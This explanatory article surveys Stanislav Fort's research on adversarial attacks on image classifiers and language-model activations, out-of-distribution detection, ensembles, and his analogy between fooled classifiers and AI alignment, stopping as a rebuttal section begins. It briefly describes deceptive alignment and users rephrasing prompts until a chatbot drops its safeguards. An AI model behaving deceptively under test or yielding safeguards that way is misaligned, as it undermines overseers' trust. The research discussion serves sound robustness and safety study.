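# Stanislav Fort on adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution detection and AI security

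## Who is Stanislav Fort, and why does he compare fooled image classifiers to misaligned AI?

Stanislav Fort is a machine-learning researcher and physicist who studies how closely neural networks agree with people when someone deliberately searches for cases where they differ. In August 2024 he argued that fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture is a small version of the AI alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act on human values and intentions.

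Fort says he started and led five projects as an AI resident at Google Brain, researched scaling and robustness as an intern at DeepMind, and worked on the Claude model and on AI research in Anthropic's Alignment team. He also led the large language model team at Stability AI and studied the security and interpretability of language models at Google DeepMind. He is now chief scientist of AISLE, which he founded with Ondřej Vlček and Jaya Baloo. The company uses AI to find and repair software flaws.

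### Classifiers and attacks on them

An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers build one by feeding a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting the network until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules by hand. A good classifier is then right most of the time on new pictures of the same kinds.

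An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misjudges it, while a person would usually see no change in its meaning. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect more than a decade ago. In Fort's example, a classifier labels a picture "tortoise" with 80% confidence. After a faint change that still leaves a tortoise to any human viewer, it labels the picture "tank" with 99.999% confidence. Attacks also carry over between models, so if an attacker alters a picture of a cat to make one network label it a car, a quite different network will often label it a car too.

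To compare attacks, researchers limit their size. The most common limit for small photographs is the L-infinity bound of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 steps. For a picture x with correct class c\*, and colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attack succeeds if it finds a change δ such that

- the model's top class for x + δ is not c\*, and
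- no entry of δ is larger than 8/255 in either direction.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the bound. Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run a set of strong attacks and count the images the model still gets right. The result is an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that had 0% robust accuracy, although it correctly classified 94.78% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

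The first number comes from a static evaluation, which uses a fixed set of inputs, and the second from a dynamic evaluation, in which an adversary searches for failures in the particular model. Developers usually try to narrow the gap with adversarial training, in which they attack the model while training it and pair the attacked images with their correct labels. This helps a good deal. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best classified 79.7% of ordinary pictures correctly and 62.3% under attack, though the attacks had a bound of 4/255, half the one above.

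### The argument of August 2024

Fort made the comparison with alignment in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), an essay he posted on 29 August 2024 to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The rest of its title calls the vision problem "a baby version of general AI alignment". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People carry an implicit vision function in their heads. It turns the sight of a tortoise into the label "tortoise", and they use it very well, but they have no access to its workings and cannot write it down for a machine.
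2. Training on labelled images nonetheless conveys the function well on average. Networks and people agree on new pictures and under heavy random noise, and large models have lately closed most of the remaining gap on unfamiliar inputs.
3. In high-dimensional spaces, failures can be so rare that nobody meets one by chance, and still so numerous that anyone who searches finds one easily. Static evaluations miss them.
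4. Adversarial training removes these failures one at a time. The space of possible pictures is too rich for that, and it gets richer with every added pixel and class, so the method cannot scale.
5. Developers convey human values and preferences to general AI systems in a similarly crude way, with no mathematical guarantee. The same kind of hidden mismatch probably exists there.
6. Vision is the more constrained problem, it has good benchmarks, and it is probably much easier. It has to be solved on the way to alignment, so safety researchers should work on it now.

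Fort backs this up with a remark that Nicholas Carlini, a prolific researcher of adversarial attacks, made at an AI safety workshop at the 2024 ICML conference. Carlini said of his own field that "we wrote over 9000 papers in ten years and got nowhere", and told the safety researchers that they had a harder problem and less time.

The charge against adversarial training is too strong. Testers measure robust accuracy on pictures that were not used in training, so a network that still classifies 62.3% of them correctly under attack has learned something that generalises beyond the attacks its developers listed. Size seems to help too. In the comparison by Reznik and colleagues, the smallest of the four networks classified 42.2% correctly under attack and the two largest classified 60.1% and 62.3%, although the training recipes also differed. Fort can fairly say that the method takes a lot of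 computation and that changes most people would not notice still make the best of these networks misclassify more than a fifth of the pictures it otherwise gets right.

### Rare by chance, easy by search

Fort's argument depends mostly on the claim about high-dimensional spaces. He had already studied that claim in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023), where he could vary the dimensions. ICLR published the paper in 2025 under a slightly longer title.

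A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an activation vector, a list of *d* numbers that the rest of the network operates on. Fort supposed that an attacker controls the activations of the first *a* tokens of a text, and measured how many of the following tokens, *t*, the attacker could dictate exactly. This makes the language model a kind of classifier whose input is whatever the attacker controls and whose classes are all the possible continuations. An image classifier may have ten or a thousand classes, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2 to the power of 16,000 possible continuations of 1,000 tokens.

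The result was a straight line. In models from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the longest continuation an attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of tokens under attack:

t_max = κ · a

The constant κ varies between models. In the strongest cases, controlling a single token's activations was enough to determine about 100 tokens of output.

Fort then converted both sides into bits. If each activation is a number of p bits and the vocabulary has V tokens, one token's activations hold d · p bits and one output token takes log₂V bits to specify. He defined the attack resistance χ as the number of input bits an attacker needs in order to settle one output bit, so that

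χ · κ · log₂V = d · p

With d = 512, p = 16, V = 50,000 and a resistance χ of 20, the formula gives a κ of about 26. Fort measured χ at roughly 16 to 25 in models that differed in size by a factor of about a hundred. He also compared attacks on activations with attacks that swap input tokens. In a model with 70 million parameters, dictating one output token required swapping about eight input tokens or controlling a twenty-fourth of one token's activations. The first number is nearly 200 times the second, but per bit of control the two kinds of attack came within a factor of two of each other.

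Fort explains this vulnerability by a mismatch between the number of dimensions an attacker controls and the number in the output. When the attacker controls many more, the regions of input space that belong to different classes lie close together, and from almost any point a small change in the right direction leads to any chosen class. The mismatch is extreme for images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. The 8/255 bound leaves each of them about 17 possible settings, so the attacker has about 12,500 bits of freedom, while the choice of one class out of ten carries 3.3 bits.

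This is good evidence that a search gives an attacker a great deal of control, and that the control grows in a regular way. It is less directly relevant to images, because the scaling law is based on how many numbers an attacker controls, not how far each one moves. People also don't look at activations, so there is no human judgement to compare with the model's output. The experiment also did not measure how often such failures occur by chance.

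Another problem with this explanation is that if a mismatch of dimensions were the whole cause, people should have adversarial examples too. Human eyes also take in a very large number of values, and people sort what they see into a modest number of categories.

### Can a small change turn a cat into a rocket?

Fort writes that no small modification would make a person take a picture of a cat for a rocket. Some researchers reply that people are safe only because nobody can compute, through a living brain, how to change each pixel to fool them. Fort disagrees and holds that, in general, such changes do not exist. He allows for some effect when a person sees a picture for only about 40 to 60 milliseconds, citing *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). In those experiments, altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly. The changes generally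 did not alter the answer of a person with unlimited time.

Other experiments show that people are partly sensitive to the image changes that fool a network. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes influenced people's judgements, though this is a much weaker effect than making people misread an image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people looked at handwritten digits that a network had misclassified after a few pixels were altered, and tried to pick the network's wrong answer. 89% did better than chance, but a person can guess the network's answer while still seeing clearly that the digit is a 4. The agreement between people and networks may also be fragile. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that it dropped to near chance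 once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a result that is awkward for Fort. People saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes that the researchers designed with ordinary networks hardly affected the answers, but those designed with adversarially trained networks had a large effect. At the largest size limit reported, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. That limit was 30 in the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all colour values. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, it amounts to about 20 steps out of 255 for every colour value. This is about two and a half times what the 8/255 bound allows, but still well below the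 usual distance between two unrelated photographs.

So Fort's claim holds at the sizes that researchers normally use for attacks on machines. The experiments did not show people with time to look mistaking a cat for a rocket, and could not have, because all nine categories were animals. His stronger claim, that such changes do not exist at all, looks shakier than it did. An adversarially trained network is a better stand-in for the human visual system than an ordinary one, and using it produced far stronger effects on people. Earlier attempts may have failed partly because their stand-ins were poor.

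If an altered picture of a dog looks like a cat to everyone who studies it, it is also hard to say in what sense it still shows a dog. As the 2018 work on hurried viewers points out, showing that people with unlimited time are wrong about a picture would require a standard of truth other than people's own labels. Fort's essay doesn't define a small change in numbers, so any counterexample can be dismissed as a different picture.

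### Robust is not the same as aligned

If people and networks both face large inputs and few categories, something else must separate them. Fort and his co-authors proposed an answer in March 2026. Salvatore and colleagues look at all the inputs to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions that set fills. For a standard network on CIFAR-10 the answer is about 3,060 out of 3,072. Photographs of any one class fill between 10 and 20, depending on the measure. In a simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the set is about

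(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. As d rises towards 3,072 this distance falls from around 500 to around 50, against 512 for two random pictures. A network's "cat" region, in other words, is so spread out that every dog and aeroplane lies close to it. In 18 networks the authors found that robust accuracy rose as the dimension fell.

That fits the facts better than a mismatch between input and output alone, because training could in principle shrink the region. The comparison with people is weaker than the numbers make it look, because it sets everything a network accepts as a cat against a sample of photographs. People also accept drawings of cats, cats in heavy noise and, if Fort is right about human vision, every slightly altered copy of every cat picture, so the full set of images people would call a cat must have many more than 20 dimensions.

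Salvatore and colleagues also report that even the most robust networks remain far from human perception by their measure, and outside evidence supports this. Reznik and colleagues paired up their four robust classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two in a pair confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched those choices about 86% of the time.

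The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the two classifiers always disagree and a person must side with one of them, so the average over all four networks has to be 50%. People could still have consistently sided with one network, but they didn't. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

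Whether this result supports Fort depends on what "solving" adversarial attacks means. If it means a high score within a pixel bound, then success would not even align a classifier's categories with ours, let alone a general AI system's values. If it means agreeing with people on any image a search might find, the result supports him, because a search again found disagreements that did not show up on ordinary test pictures.

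Another objection is that fooled classifiers have little in common with the systems that people in alignment fear. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, another forum post, describes the sceptic's worry as one about "misaligned consequentialists", systems that come out of long training by reward on extended tasks with wrong goals that they pursue competently. Fort likens adversarial failures to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under test and differently elsewhere, but the likeness is thin. The classifier that mislabels the tortoise has no strategy. It fails because somebody outside it searched for a picture that would fool it, whereas a deceptive system would choose for itself when to misbehave. Also, everyone agrees that the picture shows a tortoise, but on many questions of value there is no such agreement to use in computing robust accuracy.

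The analogy works best where something searches for weaknesses in a learned substitute for human judgement. Users do this when they try one phrasing after another until a chatbot drops its safeguards, and a training process does it when it finds outputs that a learned reward scores too highly. Altered images can still fool recent models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes an altered copy of a woman's portrait that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took for a different person, a man. But the similarity between the problems doesn't show that vision *has to* be solved on the way to alignment, because a system could have harmless or terrible aims whether or not doctored pictures fool it. It does show that failure on vision, the easier problem, is a bad sign for alignment, and that a method that worked in vision would be worth trying elsewhere.

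### Has he changed his mind?

In *Adversariální útoky*, a talk he gave in Prague in October 2024, Fort described networks as both robust on average and critically fragile, and repeated Carlini's remark. The March 2026 paper calls adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem" of misalignment at the level of perception. It adds that getting an AI system to behave as people intend, over all possible images and texts, may be harder still.

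He has become somewhat less optimistic about the warm-up problem. In 2024 he believed that researchers could make some progress on it relatively quickly. By 2026 he and his co-authors were describing a problem that had gone unsolved for a decade and a property that even the best networks lacked. He has kept working on it, and ML Anthology, a publication index, lists him as co-author of another robustness paper at ICLR 2026.

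Fort is more optimistic about software security. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a LessWrong post of January 2026, he says his company wants to secure the world's software "before strong AI systems become ubiquitous", so that those systems find few flaws in it. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, but he believes it helps defenders more. This hope depends on finding flaws and fixing them one by one, an approach he thinks is hopeless for neural networks. The two positions are compatible if flaws in programs are easier to isolate than flaws in networks. A programmer can usually find a bug and remove it, but no one can yet identify the part of a network that makes it classify a tortoise as a tank.

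## Why do ensembles of networks work, and can a network recognise an unfamiliar input?

A classifier with ten classes assigns one of them to any picture, even if the picture shows something that belongs to none. This error can occur without an attacker. Fort worked on this problem from 2019 to 2022, before he wrote about alignment.

If several networks trained on the same pictures give different answers for a new input, that input is probably unlike those pictures. An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictors into one prediction. In a deep ensemble, engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights and average the predicted probabilities. By 2019 researchers knew that deep ensembles beat many Bayesian methods, which approximate a probability distribution over a network's weights, and that their lead was largest on data unlike the training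 set. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tried to explain why.

### Different starts, different functions

The loss measures how badly a network's outputs fit the training labels for a given setting of its weights. The loss landscape is this loss pictured as a height above the space of all possible weights. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill in small steps until it settles in a low region, called a basin.

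The loss landscape has many basins, and a network's starting weights largely determine which one it ends up in. Many different functions fit the training images about equally well, so the images alone don't determine which function the network learns. Fort and colleagues found that the weights of two networks trained from different starts were nearly at right angles to each other. That alone is weak evidence that the networks learned different functions, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights without changing the function. So they also compared the networks' predictions, which differed far more between separate runs than between stages of the same run. Changing the order of the training images also added some variety, but less than changing the starting weights did.

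They then tried to get variety with less computation by sampling new networks around a single trained one. They moved its weights in random directions, switched off random parts of the network (dropout), or fitted a bell curve (a Gaussian) to the weights from the last steps of training. A diagonal Gaussian varies each weight independently, while a low-rank Gaussian varies them together along the few directions in which they had moved most. Some of the sampled networks had weights far from the original's, but their predictions remained similar.

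To compare the methods, the authors defined a diversity score:

diversity = d / (1 − a)

Here d is the share of test pictures on which the sampled network and the original predict different classes, and a is the sampled network's accuracy. The score divides d by the sampled network's error rate, 1 − a, because a less accurate network differs from the original just by making more mistakes. If a network is 90% accurate and disagrees with the original on 8% of pictures, its score is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. The score can exceed 1. If two networks were each 90% accurate on ten classes and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 18.9% of pictures by the paper's formula, for a score of 1.89. Independently trained networks fell short of this limit for unrelated errors, but they combined accuracy and diversity better than any of the sampling methods.

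Networks from independent runs disagreed much more than the others on unfamiliar inputs. The networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for digits, and the test images were photographs of street numbers from the SVHN dataset. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the members' predicted probabilities lie from the group's average, and is 0 if all members agree exactly. For groups of five networks, it was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for networks from different stages of one run, 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for the low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 for the diagonal Gaussian. When the members are nearly identical, averaging their predictions does little to reduce overconfidence.

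The small network in that experiment classified only 71% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the advantage of independent runs on ordinary test pictures was larger for harder tasks and stronger networks. A bigger limitation is that the authors measured how much the networks disagreed about street numbers, but not how well that disagreement separates street numbers from ordinary photographs.

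Later work qualified the idea that variety requires several basins. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained one network for a while, made five copies and finished training each with the pictures in a different order. All five ended in the same basin. On CIFAR-100, a single network averaged 73.44% accuracy, an ordinary ensemble of five reached 78.15%, and the five copies together reached 75.92%. Also training each copy to imitate a member of the ordinary ensemble raised the copies' combined accuracy to 77.56%.

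Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin can hold enough variety for a strong ensemble. They see no contradiction with the 2019 findings, because Fort's team sampled around finished solutions, whereas their own copies separated early in training. Their figures are also consistent with much of Fort's account. Averaging improved on the accuracy of the individual networks by 4.7 percentage points for the ordinary ensemble, 2.4 points for the plain copies and 2.2 points for the imitating copies. Imitation produced better individual networks, but averaging them helped no more than averaging the plain copies. Imitation also saves no work, because it requires training the ordinary ensemble first.

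### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the classes or data a model was trained on. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, pictures of street numbers are "far" outliers because they look nothing like the training pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures are "near" outliers because they are photographs of the same size and style, with different but related classes. For example, CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, while CIFAR-100 has buses and pickup trucks.

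A detector gives every input a score for how unusual it is. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random normal input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. In 2021 the best methods were close to 99% on street numbers but only about 85% with CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as outliers. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) applied two existing scores to the harder task in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

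The simpler one is the maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives its top class. A low value suggests an outlier. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the embedding f(x), the list of numbers in the network just before its final layer. From the training pictures one computes the average embedding μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that records how embeddings typically spread around their class averages. The score is then

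D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is the squared distance from the input's embedding to the nearest class average, measured in standard deviations along each direction. If the embedding lies 4 units from the average in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, this adds (4/2)² = 4 to the score. The same distance adds (4/0.5)² = 64 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5.

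Fort and colleagues started with a Vision Transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Its developers had pre-trained it on ImageNet-21k, a collection of labelled photographs in about 21,000 classes. Fort and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on the smaller CIFAR-100 set. The best single model, which had a convolutional front end, reached an AUROC of 96% with the Mahalanobis distance and 92% with the softmax score. Even at 96%, a threshold that caught 95% of the outliers would also have rejected 18.7% of the normal pictures.

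Next they gave the detector some examples of outliers. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes as well as the hundred normal ones, and used the total probability of the normal classes as the score. AUROC rose to 98.7% with one picture per outlier class and to 99.46% with ten. This is useful to a hospital or factory that has already seen a few odd cases. But it is easier than detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the test outliers came from the same ten classes as the examples.

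The same applies to their experiment with CLIP, an OpenAI model that was trained on 400 million picture-text pairs and measures how well a caption fits a picture. They gave it the class names of both datasets but no example pictures, and added up the probabilities of the CIFAR-100 names. They report an AUROC of 94.8% in the introduction and 94.68% in the detailed results. With only the CIFAR-100 names, the AUROC was 69.49%, so most of CLIP's success depended on being given the names of the outliers in advance.

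Fort has described such results as closing the gap to human performance, which the paper puts at 96%. The authors got this figure by testing themselves on 3,780 pictures over three sessions. They also did the reverse task, picking out CIFAR-10 pictures from a mixture, because ten classes are easier to remember than a hundred. The best network reached 98.5% on that version. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who could only click or not click, while the network could rank every picture on a fine scale. Some errors came from wrong labels in the dataset, where a fox is labelled "cat" and a kangaroo "deer".

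### Architecture or pre-training?

Several comparisons in the paper help show where the improvement came from. All the networks below were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the outliers were CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Network | Pre-training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC (Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1, convolutional | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 87.01% | 81.71% |
| BiT R101x3, convolutional | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 91.55% | 90.10% |
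| MLP-Mixer | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 90.40% | 95.31% |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 90.95% | 95.53% |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 88.71% | 93.05% |
| DINO Vision Transformer | without labels | 88.95% | 88.78% |

Pre-training was not enough by itself, since the smaller convolutional network did worse than the earlier record of 85%. Architecture made a difference of about five points between networks of similar accuracy. The transformer's attention mechanism, which relates the patches to one another, can't be the whole reason, because MLP-Mixer has no attention and did almost as well. Labels mattered too. The early-stopped transformer, which was pre-trained with labels, was 4.3 points better at detection than the DINO one, though the two were about equally accurate.

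The table has no Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 alone, so it can't show how much pre-training contributed to the best result. The "unfamiliar" classes may also have appeared in pre-training, since ImageNet-21k covers cats, dogs, frogs, ships and trucks, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. The network would have learned from its labels to separate a truck from a bus before trucks were treated as outliers. The authors didn't test for this overlap, though they remark that people who took their test had a similar general familiarity with the classes.

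*In or Out?* (2023) looked at the overlap directly by dividing the classes in NINCO, a set of outliers for ImageNet classifiers, by whether they also occur in ImageNet-21k. Most detectors did better on the classes that do. But networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were the best in both groups, led by a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis distance. Earlier exposure to the classes seems to help, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit of pre-training. However, the groups were very unequal in size (9 classes against 55) and may have differed in difficulty.

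Fort's own paper contains a cleaner test, on bacteria. The normal classes were ten kinds discovered before 2011, and the test outliers were 60 kinds discovered after 2016. Fort and his co-authors pre-trained a transformer on genetic sequences that included none of the test outliers. This raised AUROC to 77%, from a previous best of 66%. That is still far below the 96% for photographs. Short genetic sequences may be harder than photographs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of overlap, but it is a reason for caution about treating the 96% as a general ability to detect new things.

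### Fort attacks the detectors

All of these results come from static evaluations. Fort instead searched for failures in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022). He used 128 CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers, computed how each pixel should change to make the picture score as more normal, and altered the pictures in that direction in 30 small steps. He then compared them with unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures.

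Changing each colour value by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound, lowered the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance from 97.98% to 41.33%. AUROC fell from 94.28% to 27.48% for the softmax score, and from 94.68% to under 10% for CLIP. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually ranked an altered outlier as more normal than a real CIFAR-100 picture.

The relative Mahalanobis distance held up best, falling from 97.11% to 71.84%. Ren, Fort and others had proposed it in 2021. It takes the distance to each class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, so that features common to every class count for less. Averaging two detectors also helped. Two networks using the relative distance scored 69.82% and 68.53% under attack on their own and 78.64% when averaged, even though the attack targeted the average. Fort returned to ensembles as a defence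 in 2024 with CrossMax, a rule for combining predictions.

The headline figures depend on the size of the pictures Fort altered. The transformer takes pictures of 384 by 384 pixels, so he had enlarged the CIFAR pictures before altering them, which gave him 442,368 colour values to change instead of the original 3,072. In a further experiment he altered the small originals and then enlarged them, and AUROC fell only to 93.11% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.13% for the relative version. An attacker who can only submit a tiny picture therefore gains little at this bound. But most photographs in actual use are large, so the result for enlarged pictures is more relevant to them. The difference between the two results fits Fort's later argument that attacks get stronger as the attacker controls more dimensions.

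The attack was basic, and Fort chose its step size arbitrarily. A stronger attack could lower all these figures and might change the ranking of the methods. On street numbers, the relative distance's advantage had already shrunk to about nine points.

### Near-outlier detection in 2026

The 2021 result is now mainly of historical interest, partly because its benchmark became too easy. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues objected that the CIFAR tests were saturated and that nobody had defined "near" independently of how hard a task was for existing models. They used an image generator to make images that looked like the training data but belonged to none of its classes. Leading detectors, including Fort's transformer, did consistently worse on these images.

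Fine-tuning has also become less important. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used DINOv3, a newer vision model pre-trained without labels, and left its weights unchanged. They trained a small model on its embeddings of CIFAR-100 pictures, again without labels, to measure how typical a new embedding was. This detector reached an AUROC of 94.3% against CIFAR-10, close to Fort's fine-tuned networks. With the largest models, a plain Mahalanobis distance without class labels did about as well as the trained detector, so the quality of the embeddings now seems to matter more than the choice of score.

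*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides a much harder test. It identifies 655 of the standard ImageNet test pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 official classes. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Across combinations of eight classifiers and 21 detection scores, the best AUROC was 84.2%. The classifier that achieved this reached 96.7% on NINCO.

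These pictures are unusually difficult by design, since each had misled the people who labelled ImageNet, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label. They are still the kind of near outlier that a deployed system may meet. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal pictures, every method that could be used in practice accepted at least 51% of the outliers. The best of these methods compared each picture with the class names and with thousands of names of similar things suggested by a language model. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the true names of the outliers instead, the best model accepted only 6.0% of them. Fort's team found the same dependence on outlier names with CLIP in 2021, where the model's embeddings can separate the pictures but somebody has to guess what the outliers will be.

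Robustness has improved less. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked detectors for CIFAR-100 within the usual bound of 8/255. When they altered outliers to look normal, five standard scores fell to AUROCs between 5% and 11%. Their own defence, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of a picture, takes the median score, and raises it further for pictures whose scores are both high and stable. ROSS reached 44.7%, which is much better but still below chance, and about 59% on CIFAR-10. More noise also weakens detection when there is no attack. On unattacked CIFAR-10, one version of ROSS scored 91.2% with very little noise and 84.7% at the level used in the main tests.

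Stoica and colleagues used small ResNet-18 networks for these tests, so their figures don't show how well a detector built on DINOv3 would perform. Developers also can't expect a classifier to be a robust detector just because it has been through adversarial training. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional toy problem in which perfect robustness is possible. It argues that training must include attacks on both outliers and normal data, so developers again need examples of outliers in advance.

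## Did "Ensemble everything everywhere" make image classifiers robust?

Classifiers using this defence were far less robust than first reported. In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained classifiers without adversarial training. Critics then designed attacks specifically for this defence and removed most of its apparent robustness. How much is left is unclear, because Fort and the critics tested different versions.

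### The defence in three steps

First, the network receives several versions of a picture at once. The defence makes copies of a CIFAR picture that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, enlarges the small ones back to 32 pixels, and stacks all four, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. This idea comes from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny involuntary movements, so people never judge a single still frame. Each pixel in the smallest copy represents a block of 64 original pixels, so fine speckle added by an attacker tends to cancel out.

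Second, the defence takes predictions from inside the network. A deep network processes a picture in layers, and normally only the last layer predicts a class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a linear classifier to each layer of ResNet152, a deep convolutional network, and trained it to predict the class from that layer's activations. They then altered pictures to fool the last layer. This also fooled the last few layers before it, but barely changed the accuracy of the earlier ones. When they attacked an early or middle layer instead, the attack again mostly affected nearby layers. One network can therefore supply many predictors that make different mistakes, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this a self-ensemble. These experiments attacked only one layer at a time, but an attacker who knows about the self-ensemble would try to fool many layers together.

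Third, a rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. The usual method is to average the logits, the raw scores that each predictor gives to each class. An attacker can beat an average by fooling one predictor so badly that its score outweighs all the others. CrossMax subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class, and finally takes the median for each class. Here is an example with three predictors, one of them under attack, and scores in the order (cat, dog, car):

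| | Logits | After subtracting the predictor's maximum | After subtracting each class's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (−3, 0, −4) | (0, 0, −4) |
| Predictor 2 | (0, 4, 1) | (−4, 0, −3) | (−1, 0, −3) |
| Predictor 3, attacked | (0, 1, 20) | (−20, −19, 0) | (−17, −19, 0) |
| Combined | mean (0.67, 3.33, 7.33): car | | median (−1, 0, −3): dog |

For self-ensembles, "Ensemble everything everywhere" replaces the median with, for example, the third-highest score, because early layers are less accurate than late ones. The paper compares this rule to a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one very high bid doesn't set the price.

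A plain median of the logits would also have chosen "dog" in this example, but the subtractions seemed to matter against real attacks. In an ensemble of ten small networks, with changes of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction, 22% with both, and 0% with both in reverse order.

### The reported results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that is also used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences. They used a version meant for networks that use randomness. Their strongest model without adversarial training combined three self-ensembles. Within the 8/255 bound, it reached 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the RobustBench leaders at the time. A short course of adversarial training raised their model's robust accuracy to 78.13% and 51.28%.

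The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 test pictures, so they have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The CIFAR-100 figures came from 512. The CIFAR-100 result also depends on how successful attacks are counted. The paper reports that only 37.32% of the pictures were classified correctly under both attacks in the suite. The higher figure of 48.16% seems to come from showing the attacked pictures to the network again with fresh random noise. The two counts would be the same for a network without randomness. But an attacker who can submit a picture several times needs only one success, and by the stricter count of 37.32% the model was behind the CIFAR-100 leader.

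Fort and Lakshminarayanan also proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which says that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually make changes that people can understand. Attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. When they attacked their own model and allowed large changes, the attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and turned a white cloud into a snowy mountain. Starting from plain grey, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target classes. This seemed to be evidence that the model had learned something close to human categories, which is what Fort's comparison with alignment requires.

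### The first rebuttal and its error

AutoAttack is a standard attack, the same for every defence. An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works, and many defences that survive standard attacks fail against adaptive ones. In November 2024, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić et al., 2024) reported that adaptive attacks left Fort's defence with almost no robustness. Nicholas Carlini, whom Fort had quoted in August, co-wrote the paper.

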